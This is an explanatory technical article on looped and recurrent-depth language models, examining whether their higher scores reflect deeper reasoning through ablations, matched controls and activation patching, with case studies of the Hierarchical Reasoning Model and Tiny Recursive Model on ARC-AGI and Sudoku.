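# Distinguishing reasoning mechanisms from end-task accuracy in language models

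## Why a higher score does not show deeper reasoning

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next word of a text. Almost all of today's language models are transformers, which pass the text through each layer in a stack once before predicting a word. A looped model (also called a recurrent-depth or recursive model) runs some of its layers several times before it answers. Researchers have built looped models that beat ordinary ones of similar size on puzzles, arithmetic and questions that require several facts. They usually explain these results by saying that the repeated layers let the model reason more deeply.

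A higher score may come from deeper reasoning, but the score alone cannot establish that. It measures only how many answers are right, and a network can get more answers right without using longer chains of reasoning. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to experiment on the network itself. They remove parts of it, compare it with a carefully chosen competitor, or change its internal values partway through the computation and see how the answer is affected.

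### How layers limit the number of steps

A transformer splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Each layer in turn revises every list, using attention to mix in information from other tokens and a feed-forward network to transform each list on its own. After the last layer, an output layer converts the final token's list into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and the model picks the next token from those with high scores.

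A layer processes all tokens in parallel, but it cannot use its own output as input. To find the birthplace of a novel's author, a model must first identify the author, and only a later layer can look up the birthplace. The number of layers therefore limits how many dependent steps a model can complete before it produces the next word.

A model can get around the limit by writing out intermediate steps before its answer (a chain of thought). Each word it writes is fed back in at the first layer, so results from later layers can reach earlier ones. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, point out that an ordinary transformer has no other route from later layers to earlier ones. They propose measuring the longest run of computation between these readable words, and they count elementary operations because "layer"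 is an imprecise unit.

Their toy example has one input, two hidden layers of four units each and one output. The first hidden layer performs two operations in a row, multiplying and then applying a simple threshold function. The second performs four, because it multiplies, adds four numbers in two rounds of pairs, and applies the threshold. The output layer multiplies and adds in the same way, which takes three more operations and brings the total to nine. By the same method, the smallest Gemma 3 model for which they give a figure, with about one billion weights, can perform at most 4,490 operations in a row per token, and the 27-billion version at most 11,662. No one knows how many of those operations a given answer uses. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, found that a closely related measure follows the number of layers across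 models with public weights, with some exceptions.

A 32-layer model can complete some procedures that have more than 32 steps, because it can do some of the steps in parallel. For example, a network that has to combine a hundred symbols in order can combine neighbours in pairs, then pairs of pairs, and finish in about seven rounds. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) used this kind of shortcut to work out how long an input a fixed number of layers can handle. They studied regular languages, which are sets of strings that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can check in one reading from left to right. They calculated that 32 layers are enough for strings of up to 107 symbols, and 80 layers for strings of about 440,000. If the input can grow without limit, no fixed number of layers is enough, assuming standard conjectures in complexity theory.

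Other tasks are harder to compress into fewer layers. *Knee-Deep in C-RASP* (2025) reports experiments on a family of two-symbol languages, each of which depends on a longer ordering of symbols than the last. Theory predicted that each successive language would need one more layer, and the trained networks closely matched this prediction up to at least the twelfth language.

### Running the same layers again

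A looped model gets more layers in a row without storing more of them. Its central equation is

hₜ₊₁ = F(hₜ, x)

Here hₜ is the latent state after loop t, meaning the lists of numbers that one loop passes to the next. F is the repeated block of layers, and its weights (the numbers that training sets) are the same at every loop. Many designs feed in the input x again at every loop so that the state retains information about the question. The survey *Looped Transformers* (Le, Doan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the layers that a model stores from the layers that it runs. A block of four layers that runs eight times has an effective depth of 32, plus any layers before and after the loop. This saves storage, but the block still does about as much arithmetic as 32 separate layers would.

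The idea goes back to Dehghani and colleagues' 2018 Universal Transformer, which in its simplest form applies one layer repeatedly. Merrill and Sabharwal's result supports it theoretically. Their construction repeats one block of layers, and the number of repetitions grows with the logarithm of the input's length, so the same weights can serve inputs of any length.

The equation allows more steps, but nothing in it requires loop five to build on the result of loop four. Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026) point out in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* that sharing weights does not fix what each loop does, because the state that enters the block is different each time. Training that checks only the final answer does not fix how the model reaches it either.

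### What else raises a score

If a looped model outscores an ordinary one, the simplest explanation is that it did more computation. Running a block eight times takes eight times as much computation as running it once, and extra computation can help without lengthening any chain of steps. For instance, some models process blank "pause" tokens before they answer, which gives every layer more positions to work with but doesn't add layers.

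Difficulty in training can also produce the gap. A deep stack of separate layers is hard to train, so a looped model may score higher because the unlooped model never learned properly. In *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization*, Fan, Du and colleagues (2024) report that one of their unlooped networks, twenty times as deep as the looped block, did worse at addition even on problems no longer than those in its training. They attribute this to the difficulty of training such a deep model.

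Sharing weights may also act as regularisation, a restriction that keeps a network from fitting chance patterns in its training data. Le and colleagues discuss a comparison between a model that ran a 12-layer block twice and a model with 24 separate layers, both trained on the same amount of text. The looped model averaged 34.3 on mathematical word problems, and the other averaged 29.3. Both apply 24 layers in a row, so greater depth cannot explain the five-point difference. The looped model was slightly worse at predicting ordinary text.

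Sometimes a higher score reflects a flaw in the test. Gan, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, a survey of the theory of language models, note that test questions leak into training data, so evaluators have to separate reasoning from recall. A model that memorizes the leaked questions better will score higher without working out the answers.

Voting can also raise a score without making the reasoning in any single attempt deeper. Many systems attempt a question several times and submit the most common answer. If each attempt at a yes-or-no question has a 60% chance of being right, and the attempts are independent, the majority answer from five attempts is right 68% of the time.

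A higher score can also come from shortcuts, which reach the right answer without the steps the task's designers had in mind. *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* (Chapra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measured how often right answers come with wrong steps. Five language models were given tasks of 5 to 50 steps involving moves on a small grid, updates to seven variables, or shifting alliances among ten agents. The models had to write out each step, and a program checked these steps against the correct sequence. In 14.5% of the correct final answers, the written steps had departed from that sequence.

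The share of correct answers reached without correct steps varied widely. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it was 8% on the variables task and 56% on the alliance task, the hardest, where the model gave only 25 correct answers in 400 trials. Chapra and colleagues regard such cases as lucky guesses, and when they checked 20 of them on the alliance task, they found no valid alternative route. The five models tested are ordinary transformers that newer systems have long overtaken. The benchmark also grades only what a model writes, which may not match what it computes, since a model could work out a step correctly and write it down wrongly. The result is therefore good evidence that a correct answer does not show that the written steps are correct, but weak evidence about the underlying computation.

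Here, deeper reasoning means that later steps depend on the results of earlier ones, and that the answer depends on those steps. A model does not meet this definition if it computes a correct chain of intermediate results but answers from something else, or if its answer rests on a lot of computation done in parallel. Many researchers use the term more broadly, for any success at mathematical problems or any computation in latent states, and some shortcuts count as reasoning in that sense. Deeper reasoning in the narrow sense is not necessarily better, since a shortcut that always works is a good algorithm and often uses less computation.

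### Two ways to find a parity

The parity of a row of bits is 1 if the row has an odd number of ones and 0 if it has an even number. Two looped models could each run one loop per bit and get the parity of every row right.

In each loop, the running model takes the next bit in the row and flips its running parity if that bit is 1. On the row 1 0 1 1, the running parity goes 1, 1, 0, 1, and the last value is the answer. Fan and colleagues showed that parity has a solution of this general kind, in which every loop shifts the row by one place and combines one more bit with the result so far.

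The counting model finds the answer in its first loop and holds it until the end. Such a model is possible. In *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (2022), Chiang and Cholak set a transformer's weights by hand so that its first attention layer averages over the whole row. For 1 0 1 1, the average is 3/4, which gives a count of three ones. A second layer then determines whether the count is odd or even.

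Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026) proved in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* that a single transformer layer cannot compute the parity of a row of bits of arbitrary length. Changing any one bit changes the parity, but the output of a one-layer transformer is sensitive, on average, to only about the square root of the number of bits. They also constructed a four-layer transformer that computes parity for a row of any length. A looped model with a four-layer block could therefore do the whole calculation in one loop, though training might not find the necessary weights.

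Accuracy cannot separate the two models. Their behaviour under interference can.

| Test on the row 1 0 1 1 | Running model | Counting model |
|---|---|---|
| Decode the state after each loop | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Stop after three loops | 0 (wrong) | 1 (right) |
| Double the row to eight bits, keep four loops | right on half of all rows | right, if its counting extends to eight bits |
| Double the row to eight bits, run eight loops | right | right, on the same condition |
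| After loop two, insert the state from a run on 1 1 0 1 | 0 | 1 |
| After loop two, insert the state from a run on 1 0 1 0 | 1 | 0 |

The swap with 1 1 0 1 is the most informative. Both rows have parity 1, so neither run would answer 0 without the swap, but the running model does answer 0 after it. The running parity after two loops on 1 1 0 1 is 0, and the model then updates it with the last two bits of its own row, which change it to 1 and back to 0. In the counting model, the swapped-in state already contains the final answer, 1, so the model still answers 1.

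### What each test can and cannot show

Stopping the loops early is an ablation, in which researchers remove or blank a part and see what changes. An ablation is only informative when tested on many rows. On 1 0 1 1, the running model has the right answer after two loops, but over all possible rows it is right only half the time if even one loop is missing. A drop in accuracy shows that the missing part was necessary but not what it did, and some of the drop may come from an output layer that was never trained on half-finished states.

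A matched control is a comparison model that is alike in stated respects but lacks the feature under test. Fan and colleagues compared their looped model with an ordinary stack twenty times as deep as the looped block, the same stack with pause tokens added, and a model that always ran its shared block twenty times. All three did worse than the looped model on longer problems, which is evidence against extra depth, extra positions or shared weights being the whole explanation. But the looped model also had the advantage of training examples that specified how many loops to run, and in the parity test it ran one loop for each bit in the row. A control can rule out only the features it shares with the tested model as explanations, and researchers disagree about whether controls for large language models should match stored weights, executed layers or training compute.

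Longer rows test length generalisation, the ability to solve problems longer than any in training. Fan and colleagues trained on rows of up to 20 bits and got near-perfect accuracy on rows of more than 40. Memory is unlikely to explain this result, but the result does not show that the model keeps a running parity, since a good counting method would also work on longer rows. Failure is also ambiguous, because a model can have a step-by-step procedure and still stop at the wrong step. Wu and colleagues trained three looped parity models on up to 20 bits, and on rows of 101 to 500 bits their average accuracy was between 35% and 45%, no better than guessing. In one of them, the right answer could still be read at around 60 bits, but it appeared one loop too early, and the timing error grew by about one loop per hundred bits.

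Two methods examine the states directly. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a given fact, such as the running parity, from the latent state. If the probe succeeds, the state contains the fact, but the model may not use it. For example, the counting model's state could still hold the full row, and a powerful enough probe could compute the running parity from that. The difference between containing a fact and using it matters a good deal for the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a looped puzzle solver. The logit lens needs no extra training, because it decodes an intermediate state through the model's own output layer to see which word the state makes most likely. It produced the first line of the table. But intermediate states may be in a format the output layer cannot decode, so a meaningless reading does not prove that the fact is absent.

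Kaissis, Mildenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Step-resolved data attribution for looped transformers*, examined the states of a looped model trained to compute parity on rows of up to 21 bits. The model scored 100% on 40-bit rows. On the alternating row 0 1 0 1..., the state at the answer position moved through a cycle of four. Computing a running parity would produce this cycle, because the parity on this row goes 0, 1, 1, 0 and then repeats. A counter that tracked loops in fours would also produce it, but would give every 40-bit row the same answer and be right about half the time. A crude readout based only on which of the four states the model was in got about 93% of the 40-bit test rows right. Running parity is therefore the better explanation, though a readout cannot show that later loops use the states it decodes.

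Activation patching directly tests whether later steps depend on earlier ones. It replaces a latent state in one run with the state from another run, as in the last two lines of the table. The choice of row matters because a third kind of model might recount the full row at every loop, since it receives the input again each time. Swapping a state would then make no difference, and the model would answer 1 in both swaps. The row 1 1 0 1 distinguishes this recounting model from the running model, but the row 1 0 1 0 does not.

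In Fan and colleagues' solution, the state includes a shifted copy of the row, so swapping the entire state may bring over the other row's unread bits along with its running parity. The researcher would have to swap only the part that holds the parity. A state from another row can also conflict with the input in ways that never arose in training, which makes a garbled answer hard to interpret.

Finally, researchers check whether the state settles at a fixed point, meaning a state that another loop leaves unchanged. If each loop halves a number and adds 1, then starting at 0 gives 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on towards 2, which is the fixed point because 2/2 + 1 = 2. Fan and colleagues saw similar behaviour in their models for addition, copying and multiplication, which kept the solution for several further loops although they were not trained to do so. They did not report this for the parity model.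 Once a state has settled, more loops change nothing, so any gain must have come from earlier ones. But a wrong answer can be as stable as a right one, and the counting model settles after a single loop.

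## The Hierarchical Reasoning Model on ARC-AGI: which part earns the score

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) is a looped model for grid puzzles, released in June 2025 by the Singapore company Sapient Intelligence. It has 27 million weights and became widely known for outscoring some far larger language models on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. The design combines two modules, repeated loops, an unusual training method and a vote over a thousand attempts. Other researchers have since removed or replaced most of these parts to see which produce the score.

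François Chollet devised ARC-AGI in 2019 to test whether a system can work out an unfamiliar rule. Each task gives two or three example pairs of coloured grids, and one hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver has two attempts to apply that rule to a new grid and must get every cell of the output right. The 2019 puzzles are now called ARC-AGI-1, and a harder set from 2025 is called ARC-AGI-2.

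### Two modules inside an outer loop

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, describe a low-level module f_L and a high-level module f_H. Each has its own latent state, and x is the puzzle:

z_L ← f_L(z_L, z_H, x)

z_H ← f_H(z_H, z_L)

The low-level module updates its state at every step, and the high-level module updates only after a set number of low-level steps. Each module is a stack of four transformer layers. In the standard setting, the low-level module runs twice and the high-level module runs once, and the model then repeats this sequence once, for a total of six module runs, or 24 layers in a row. An output layer then produces a complete answer grid from the high-level state.

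All of this is one outer loop. The model then feeds both states back in and repeats the loop, up to 16 times. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) puts the effective depth of the full run at 384 layers.

Training compares the model's answer grid with the correct one after every outer loop and updates the weights before the next loop begins. Wang and colleagues call this deep supervision. To save memory, each update uses only the last run of each module and ignores earlier outer loops. Each outer loop is therefore trained to produce the finished answer from whatever state it receives, with no reward for correct intermediate steps.

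After each outer loop, a small extra output estimates whether the model should stop or continue. In training, this estimate determines when the model moves on to another puzzle, which on Sudoku happens after fewer than two loops on average. But in testing, the released code almost always runs the maximum number of loops.

For each ARC prediction, HRM receives one grid and a puzzle identifier, without the task's example pairs. The identifier is a list of numbers that stands for one task, and training adjusts it along with the model's weights. The training data include the example pairs from the test tasks but not the answers to the test grids. Wang and colleagues also rotate, flip, shift and recolour the tasks (augmentation) to make up to 1,000 variants of each, every one with its own identifier. At test time, the model produces answers for 1,000 variants of a grid, a program reverses the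 changes, and the two most common answers become the two attempts.

### What the designers claimed

Wang and colleagues present HRM as an architecture that "attains significant computational depth", with a high-level module for "slow, abstract planning" and a low-level module for "rapid, detailed computations". They argue that an ordinary recurrent network tends to settle at a fixed point too early. In HRM, each high-level update gives the low-level module a new context, so the low-level state has to start settling again. They call this hierarchical convergence.

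In June 2025, "Hierarchical Reasoning Model" reported a headline score of 40.3% for HRM on the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1, compared with 34.5% for OpenAI's o3-mini-high and 21.2% for Claude 3.7. It also compared HRM with an ordinary transformer trained in its place, and reported that the hierarchical framework and adaptive halting together brought "more than a twofold performance improvement". Jolicoeur-Martineau lists that baseline at 21.0%, so the gain is slightly under twofold. The larger problem is that the comparison added the hierarchy and the adaptive outer loop at the same time, so it cannot show which of them raised the score.

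Wang and colleagues offer separate evidence that the two modules take on different roles. They used the participation ratio to measure how many independent directions each module's state varies in. The ratio equals k when the variation spreads evenly over k directions. After training on Sudoku, it was about 90 for the high-level module and 30 for the low-level one, while in an untrained network both were near 41. Recordings from mouse cortex show a similar ordering between higher and lower areas. Training seems to make the modules different, but a difference in their states need not affect the answers, and Wang and colleagues call the evidence correlational. They also concede that extra loops at test time bring minimal gains on ARC, which they attribute to ARC solutions needing only a few transformations.

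### Replacing the hierarchy

In August 2025, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, published its own tests of HRM in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. It first checked the score on 100 "semi-private" ARC-AGI-1 tasks, which are not online. HRM got 32% of them right, compared with 41% of the public tasks. ARC Prize considers this nine-point drop on the high side of normal, but would have expected a score of about 10% or less if the model had overfitted to the public set. The sample is also small, so the 32% has a standard error of nearly five points. The score was therefore real, although HRM got only 2% on ARC-AGI-2.

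Konstantin Schürholt, a researcher at the AI laboratory Ndea, then led a series of ablations on the public tasks. One ablation replaced both modules with an ordinary transformer that had the same number of weights, and kept everything else the same, including the outer loop. The two models scored about equally with a single outer loop. HRM was ahead with more loops, but only by up to about five points, and the gap narrowed as loops were added. Jolicoeur-Martineau gives the scores as 39.0% for HRM and 35.7% for the transformer.

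The two models had the same number of weights, but HRM did more computation. It stores eight layers and runs 24 in each outer loop, whereas an ordinary transformer runs each of its layers once. ARC Prize notes that this may explain part of the difference in scores. If so, the division into a slow and a fast module contributes even less than the gap suggests. Nobody had tuned the transformer's training settings either, which also weakens the case for the hierarchy.

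These results do not settle the question of depth, because the transformer also ran inside the outer loop. Eight layers run 16 times would already give it an effective depth of 128. ARC Prize also tried more and fewer steps of each module within an outer loop, and every change from the standard setting lowered the score. If depth inside the loop were the limiting factor, more steps should have helped. But more steps may also be harder to train when the weight updates account for only the last of them.

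### Loops in training and loops in answering

The outer loop made a much larger difference. ARC Prize trained versions of HRM with different maximum numbers of outer loops. Going from one loop to two, which first lets the model refine an answer, added 13 points, and going from one to eight doubled the score. Letting the model learn when to halt, instead of always running 16 loops, changed the score by only a few points.

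These versions differed in how they were trained as well as in how long they ran, so their scores alone don't show that deeper reasoning helped. To separate the two, ARC Prize took a model trained with up to 16 loops and had it answer after only one. It scored more than 15 points higher than the model trained with one loop.

Both models in that comparison answer after a single outer loop, with the same architecture and the same effective depth of 24 layers, so the 15-point advantage must come from the weights. Jolicoeur-Martineau reports scores of 39% with deep supervision and 19% without it. If training with more loops raises the single-loop score from 19% to above 34%, running the other fifteen loops when the model answers adds less than five points. This split is approximate because it combines rounded figures from two accounts of the same tests, but it agrees with Wang and colleagues'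 remark that extra loops bring little on ARC.

Any claim about reasoning depth therefore has to state whether the loops help during training or while the model is answering. A claim that HRM reasons for longer concerns what happens between receiving a grid and answering. Loops in training can help in other ways, by giving the model several corrections per puzzle and by training it on half-finished states. Wang and colleagues describe the loss at every outer loop as a form of regularisation. ARC Prize's test does not separate these effects. It also does not show whether the model reasons in several steps within a single outer loop, which is possible because 24 layers are enough for a fair number of dependent steps. Training with many loops might even teach a model to do in one loop what it would otherwise have done in several.

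### Where the model works out the rule

HRM's training set for ARC had 960 tasks: 400 from the benchmark's training set, 160 from the related ConceptARC collection, and the 400 evaluation tasks. When ARC Prize trained the model on only the evaluation tasks' example pairs, it still scored 31%, about three quarters of the 41% it scored with the full set. The model therefore reached most of its score without training on tasks outside the evaluation set, though it could still have learned from what the evaluation tasks have in common.

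ARC Prize concludes that HRM does most of its learning at test time, when training encodes a small program for each task in the weights. It likens this to a method by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu that trains a network of 76,000 weights on one task at a time and reaches about 20% on ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize speculates that HRM might score about the same if it were trained on each task separately, but it did not have time to test this.

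People solve an ARC task by studying the examples, guessing the rule and applying it. HRM learns from the examples during training, so whatever it has learned about the rule is already stored in the weights and the identifier when it receives the test grid. The loops only have to apply it. The language models in Wang and colleagues' comparison had to find the rule from examples in the prompt, so their scores come from a different procedure.

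Augmentation also mattered, again mostly in training. ARC Prize found that 300 variants per task did almost as well as 1,000, and even 30 came within 4% of the best result. Reducing the number of votes hurt models less if they had trained on many variants.

### A flat version on Sudoku

Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, removed the hierarchy differently, by dropping the high-level module, doubling the low-level one to eight layers, and updating a single state once per outer loop. On Sudoku the flat model did as well as HRM or slightly better, and its run took 1 hour 48 minutes instead of 4 hours 21 minutes on the same type of chip. This fills a gap in ARC Prize's test, where HRM had more computation than the model it was compared with, because here the flat model had less computation than HRM.

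Ge and colleagues also used the model's halting output to decide when it should stop, and found that the model was most accurate when it ran every loop. Halting saves training time, but they saw no improvement in the answers.

Ge and colleagues compare HRM's training to that of diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise over many rounds. HRM is closest to consistency models, which learn to jump from any noisy version of an image straight to the clean one. HRM learns to jump from any intermediate state straight to the solution, and a well-trained HRM often needs only two to four outer loops to solve a Sudoku. This makes it less surprising that a single loop accounts for so much of HRM's score on ARC. It also led Ge and colleagues to ask whether HRM is really recurrent or works more like a very deep ordinary network, but their experiments do not settle the question.

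Ge and Liao's 2026 overview, *Can a Neural Network Think Before It Speaks?*, concludes that the performance comes from repeated refinement rather than the hierarchy. *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025), which introduces another looped puzzle solver, interprets the evidence the same way. That conclusion needs qualifying for ARC, where most of the benefit of refinement comes from training with it.

### The Tiny Recursive Model

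In October 2025 Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung, published a simpler design called the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM). It keeps HRM's outer loop, the loss at every loop, the puzzle identifiers and the voting, but replaces HRM's two modules with a single two-layer network. The network stores a current answer y and a working state z. It updates z six times and then y once, and does this three times per outer loop, so each outer loop applies 42 layers in sequence. With 7 million weights, TRM scored 44.6% on the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2, compared with 40.3% and 5.0% for HRM.

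Jolicoeur-Martineau's ablations all used Sudoku-Extreme, a set of very hard Sudokus with only 1,000 training puzzles. Each row below shows the best version with one feature changed.

| Version of TRM | Layers per outer loop | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Best version | 42 | 87.4% |
| Separate networks for y and z | 42 | 82.4% |
| No averaging of the weights during training | 42 | 79.9% |
| Attention between cells instead of fixed connections | 42 | 74.7% |
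| Weight adjustments from the last updates only, as in HRM | 42 | 56.5% |
| Four-layer network, fewer repetitions | 48 | 79.5% |
| Two-layer network, fewer repetitions | 12 | 73.7% |

Cutting the depth from 42 layers to 12 lowered the score by about 14 points. Going back to HRM's way of adjusting the weights, with the depth unchanged, lowered it by 31. A version with 72 layers per outer loop solved 84.2%, so adding depth did not keep helping. Depth matters on this task, but less than how the model learns to use it. The shallower model also trained with fewer repetitions, so the 14-point drop does not isolate the effect of depth in answering.

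These results may not carry over to ARC. On Sudoku, the version with fixed connections beat the version with attention by 13 points, but on ARC-AGI-1 it scored only 29.6%, far behind. Jolicoeur-Martineau also reports having no theory of why repeating a small network works better than using a larger, deeper one, but suspects that the small network overfits less.

### Votes, identifiers and recursion steps

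*Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, December 2025) tested a trained copy of TRM that ARC Prize had made public. It counted only the model's first choice on each of the 400 public evaluation tasks, so its figures are not directly comparable with scores that allow two attempts.

The model got 40.00% of tasks right with 1,000 variants and a vote, and 29.25% with one pass over the original grid. Voting therefore added 10.75 points, or 43 of 400 tasks. ARC Prize found a smaller effect of voting in HRM, but it mostly compared large pools with smaller ones, whereas Roye-Azar and colleagues compared voting with a single attempt.

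Roye-Azar and colleagues then left the grids alone and changed the puzzle identifiers. Accuracy fell from 40% to zero when the identifier was blank or belonged to a random other puzzle. They suggest that the identifier works like a key that retrieves a stored procedure for one task, which the shared network then carries out. They present this as a hypothesis, since they did not look inside the network. The drop to zero is to be expected, because the model never receives the example pairs. Without the identifier it has no information about which rule to apply, and a person who saw only the test grid would fail as well. The result does confirm that the model cannot work out a new task's rule from the input it gets and needs more training to do so.

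The third test decoded an answer after each recursion step. Accuracy was 38.25% after the first step and 40.38%, 40.13% and 40.50% after the next three. Running the model for six steps brought no further change. The total gain after the first step was nine tasks out of 400. On these 400 tasks, the trained model behaves much more like a single-pass system than one that builds up an answer over many steps.

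Two details of the design limit that conclusion. The researchers ran the full vote at every depth, and a vote can hide improvements in individual attempts, so later steps might help a single pass more than they help the total. They also do not explain how the four steps, which they call latent cycles, relate to TRM's outer loops, and it is unclear how many layers the model has run by the first reading. They limit their claims to this one copy of the model, which has a recursion depth of four, while Jolicoeur-Martineau's best version has six.

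In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small ordinary transformer from scratch on the ARC tasks, again with a learned identifier for each puzzle but with no looped block. It matched TRM on the public set in early 2026, so a score of around 44% does not show that a model uses a looped mechanism. The comparison with TRM is not a matched control, because the transformer writes its answer one token at a time and can build on what it has already written.

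### Where ARC-AGI stands now

None of these scores is close to the best today. In December 2025, ARC Prize (2025) reported a top score of 24% on ARC-AGI-2 in its own competition, which limits computing power. It also reported 37.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 54% for a system built on Gemini 3 Pro. ARC Prize gave TRM its first prize for papers. It suspected that newer language models had absorbed ARC material in training, after Gemini 3 used the benchmark's colour code although the prompt didn't mention it.

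A year later, ARC-AGI-2 is largely solved. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that on December 4, 2026, four teams passed 85% on the private tasks, and Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. Its agents use a language model with 176 billion weights, thousands of times as many as HRM has, to write and test programs for each task. Frieder credits its performance to many complementary choices rather than any single component.

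The current version, ARC-AGI-3, replaced still grids with small games whose rules the player must discover. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the benchmark's semi-private games in September 2026, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the winner of the December competition reached 72.56%.

### What removing parts can establish

Ablations of HRM and TRM either retrain the model with a part changed, which tests whether the score requires that part, or alter a trained model, which tests whether that model relies on it. ARC Prize replaced HRM's hierarchy and trained the new model from scratch, so the remaining parts could adapt. The small loss shows that HRM's score does not require a hierarchy, though a trained HRM may still rely on its high-level module. Roye-Azar and colleagues instead changed the identifiers of a trained model. Their result shows that this model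 depends on them, but a model trained without identifiers might also do well. HRM's designers told ARC Prize that earlier versions, which received the example pairs directly, had worked well on larger ARC-like datasets.

Explaining why a change to a model lowers its accuracy can take a further experiment. When Jolicoeur-Martineau merged TRM's answer and working state into one, accuracy on Sudoku fell from 87.4% to 71.9%. The proposed explanation was that the model needs somewhere separate to keep its current answer. Liao and Poggio later built a model with a single state and fed the state from the start of each outer loop into every later step. Ge and Liao report that it matched TRM on Sudoku. This result raised the possibility that the second state had helped mainly by preserving earlier information, which *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) still treats as a conjecture.

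We can't divide the score among the parts by adding up the losses from removing each one. TRM loses all of its 40 points without the right identifier, and 10.75 of the same 40 without voting. Each figure applies only when the other parts are in place.

Ablation is most useful when it holds one explanation fixed, as ARC Prize did by comparing two models of equal depth at a single outer loop. The comparison showed that most of the benefit of HRM's loops on ARC does not come from running them at test time. It could not show whether later steps within the models' 24 layers use the results of earlier ones. Testing that requires activation patching, and ARC is poorly suited to it because every task has a different rule. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) therefore left ARC out of its patching experiments and used puzzles with fixed rules.

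## The same model on Sudoku: gradual deduction or repeated guessing

Sudoku is easier than ARC-AGI to study loop by loop because its rules are fixed. HRM solves 55.0% of the puzzles in Sudoku-Extreme. In *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, Ren and Liu (2026) examined how. They concluded that the outer loops give HRM more chances to land on a state that happens to be right, which they call guessing. They had expected each loop to improve on the grid from the last one.

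### The fixed point behind the one-step gradient

Training adjusts each weight according to its gradient, the rate at which the error changes when that weight changes. In a looped model, an exact gradient includes the weight's effect on the final state through every loop. HRM counts only the effect through the last run of each module, an approximation called the one-step gradient.

HRM's designers justify it by assuming that the state has reached a fixed point z*. If F is one outer loop, x the puzzle and θ the weights, then

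z* = F(z*, x; θ)

Differentiating both sides gives

dz*/dθ = (I − J)⁻¹ ∂F/∂θ

Here I is the identity matrix, and J measures how much a small change in the state entering the loop changes the state leaving it. If J is close to zero, the exact gradient is close to ∂F/∂θ, which involves only the last loop.

Suppose each loop halves a number and adds θ. The fixed point is 2θ, so raising θ by 0.1 raises the fixed point by 0.2. The one-step gradient includes only the 0.1 added in the last loop. It has the right direction but half the right size, because J is 1/2. If the state has not settled, the equation does not hold, and the argument is no reason to trust even the gradient's direction.

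### Puzzles with one blank

On Sudoku-Extreme the assumption seemed sound, since later loops did not change HRM's correct answers. Because those test puzzles are as hard as the training puzzles, Ren and Liu also tested easier ones, made by blanking a single row or a single cell in completed grids. HRM's answers stayed stable on only about 75% of these puzzles. In one example it had the right answer after two loops and then replaced it, a case of overthinking. In others it never produced a correct grid, although only one digit was missing. HRM's design does not force it to copy the given digits, so it can get those wrong too.

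Ren and Liu attribute the failures on easy puzzles to training, which targets the finished answer in every outer loop and so gives the model little practice with nearly finished grids. When they added an easier copy of each training puzzle, with some of the blanks filled in, these failures disappeared and accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme rose to 59.9%.

A model that had learned to apply the rules of Sudoku in general could fill in a single blank. But an easy puzzle differs from the last stage of a hard one, where the input still has all its original blanks and only the latent state has changed. HRM could therefore work through familiar puzzles step by step and still fail on an input unlike any in its training.

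In *Dynamical Systems Theory Behind a Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, Es'kin and Smorkalov (2026) trained a model directly for stability by adding penalties that push its state towards a stable point. The model has 5 million weights and solved 93.7% of Sudoku-Extreme puzzles. They also changed other parts of the training, so stability may not account for the whole gain.

### A smooth average and sudden solutions

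Averaged over all test puzzles, HRM's error falls smoothly from loop to loop. On a single puzzle, it usually falls quickly to a fairly low level and stays there for many loops before dropping suddenly to zero, if it ever does. The average can fall smoothly even when no single puzzle improves gradually. For example, if ten puzzles each have an error of 1 until solved, and the model solves one per loop, the average falls by 0.1 per loop.

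Ren and Liu plotted the latent states in two dimensions and found four kinds of trajectory.

| Kind | What the latent state does | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial success | Reaches the solution in the first few loops | Right |
| Non-trivial success | Lingers near one point for many loops, then jumps to the solution | Right |
| Trivial failure | Wanders or oscillates | Wrong |
| Non-trivial failure | Settles at a fixed point that is not the solution | Wrong |

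They do not report how common each kind is. On 30-by-30 mazes, non-trivial success is very rare. When HRM finds the path, it nearly always does so early, and most failures come from instability. The long plateau is therefore not a general feature of HRM's loops.

### Wrong answers that hold the state

The non-trivial cases involve spurious fixed points, which are stable states that decode to a wrong grid. Ren and Liu started HRM from many states on one puzzle. It reached the solution in one or two loops when it started nearer the correct fixed point, but it stayed at the wrong one for many loops or permanently when it started nearer to that. Ren and Liu call such a pair of fixed points rival attractors.

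They suggest that a wrong grid can hold the state because it breaks few rules. Their measure counts the conflicts in a decoded grid ŷ:

E(ŷ) = Σ_u Σ_d max(0, count(d, u) − 1)

Here u runs over the 27 rows, columns and boxes, d runs over the digits 1 to 9, and count(d, u) is the number of times d appears in u. E is zero only for a legal grid.

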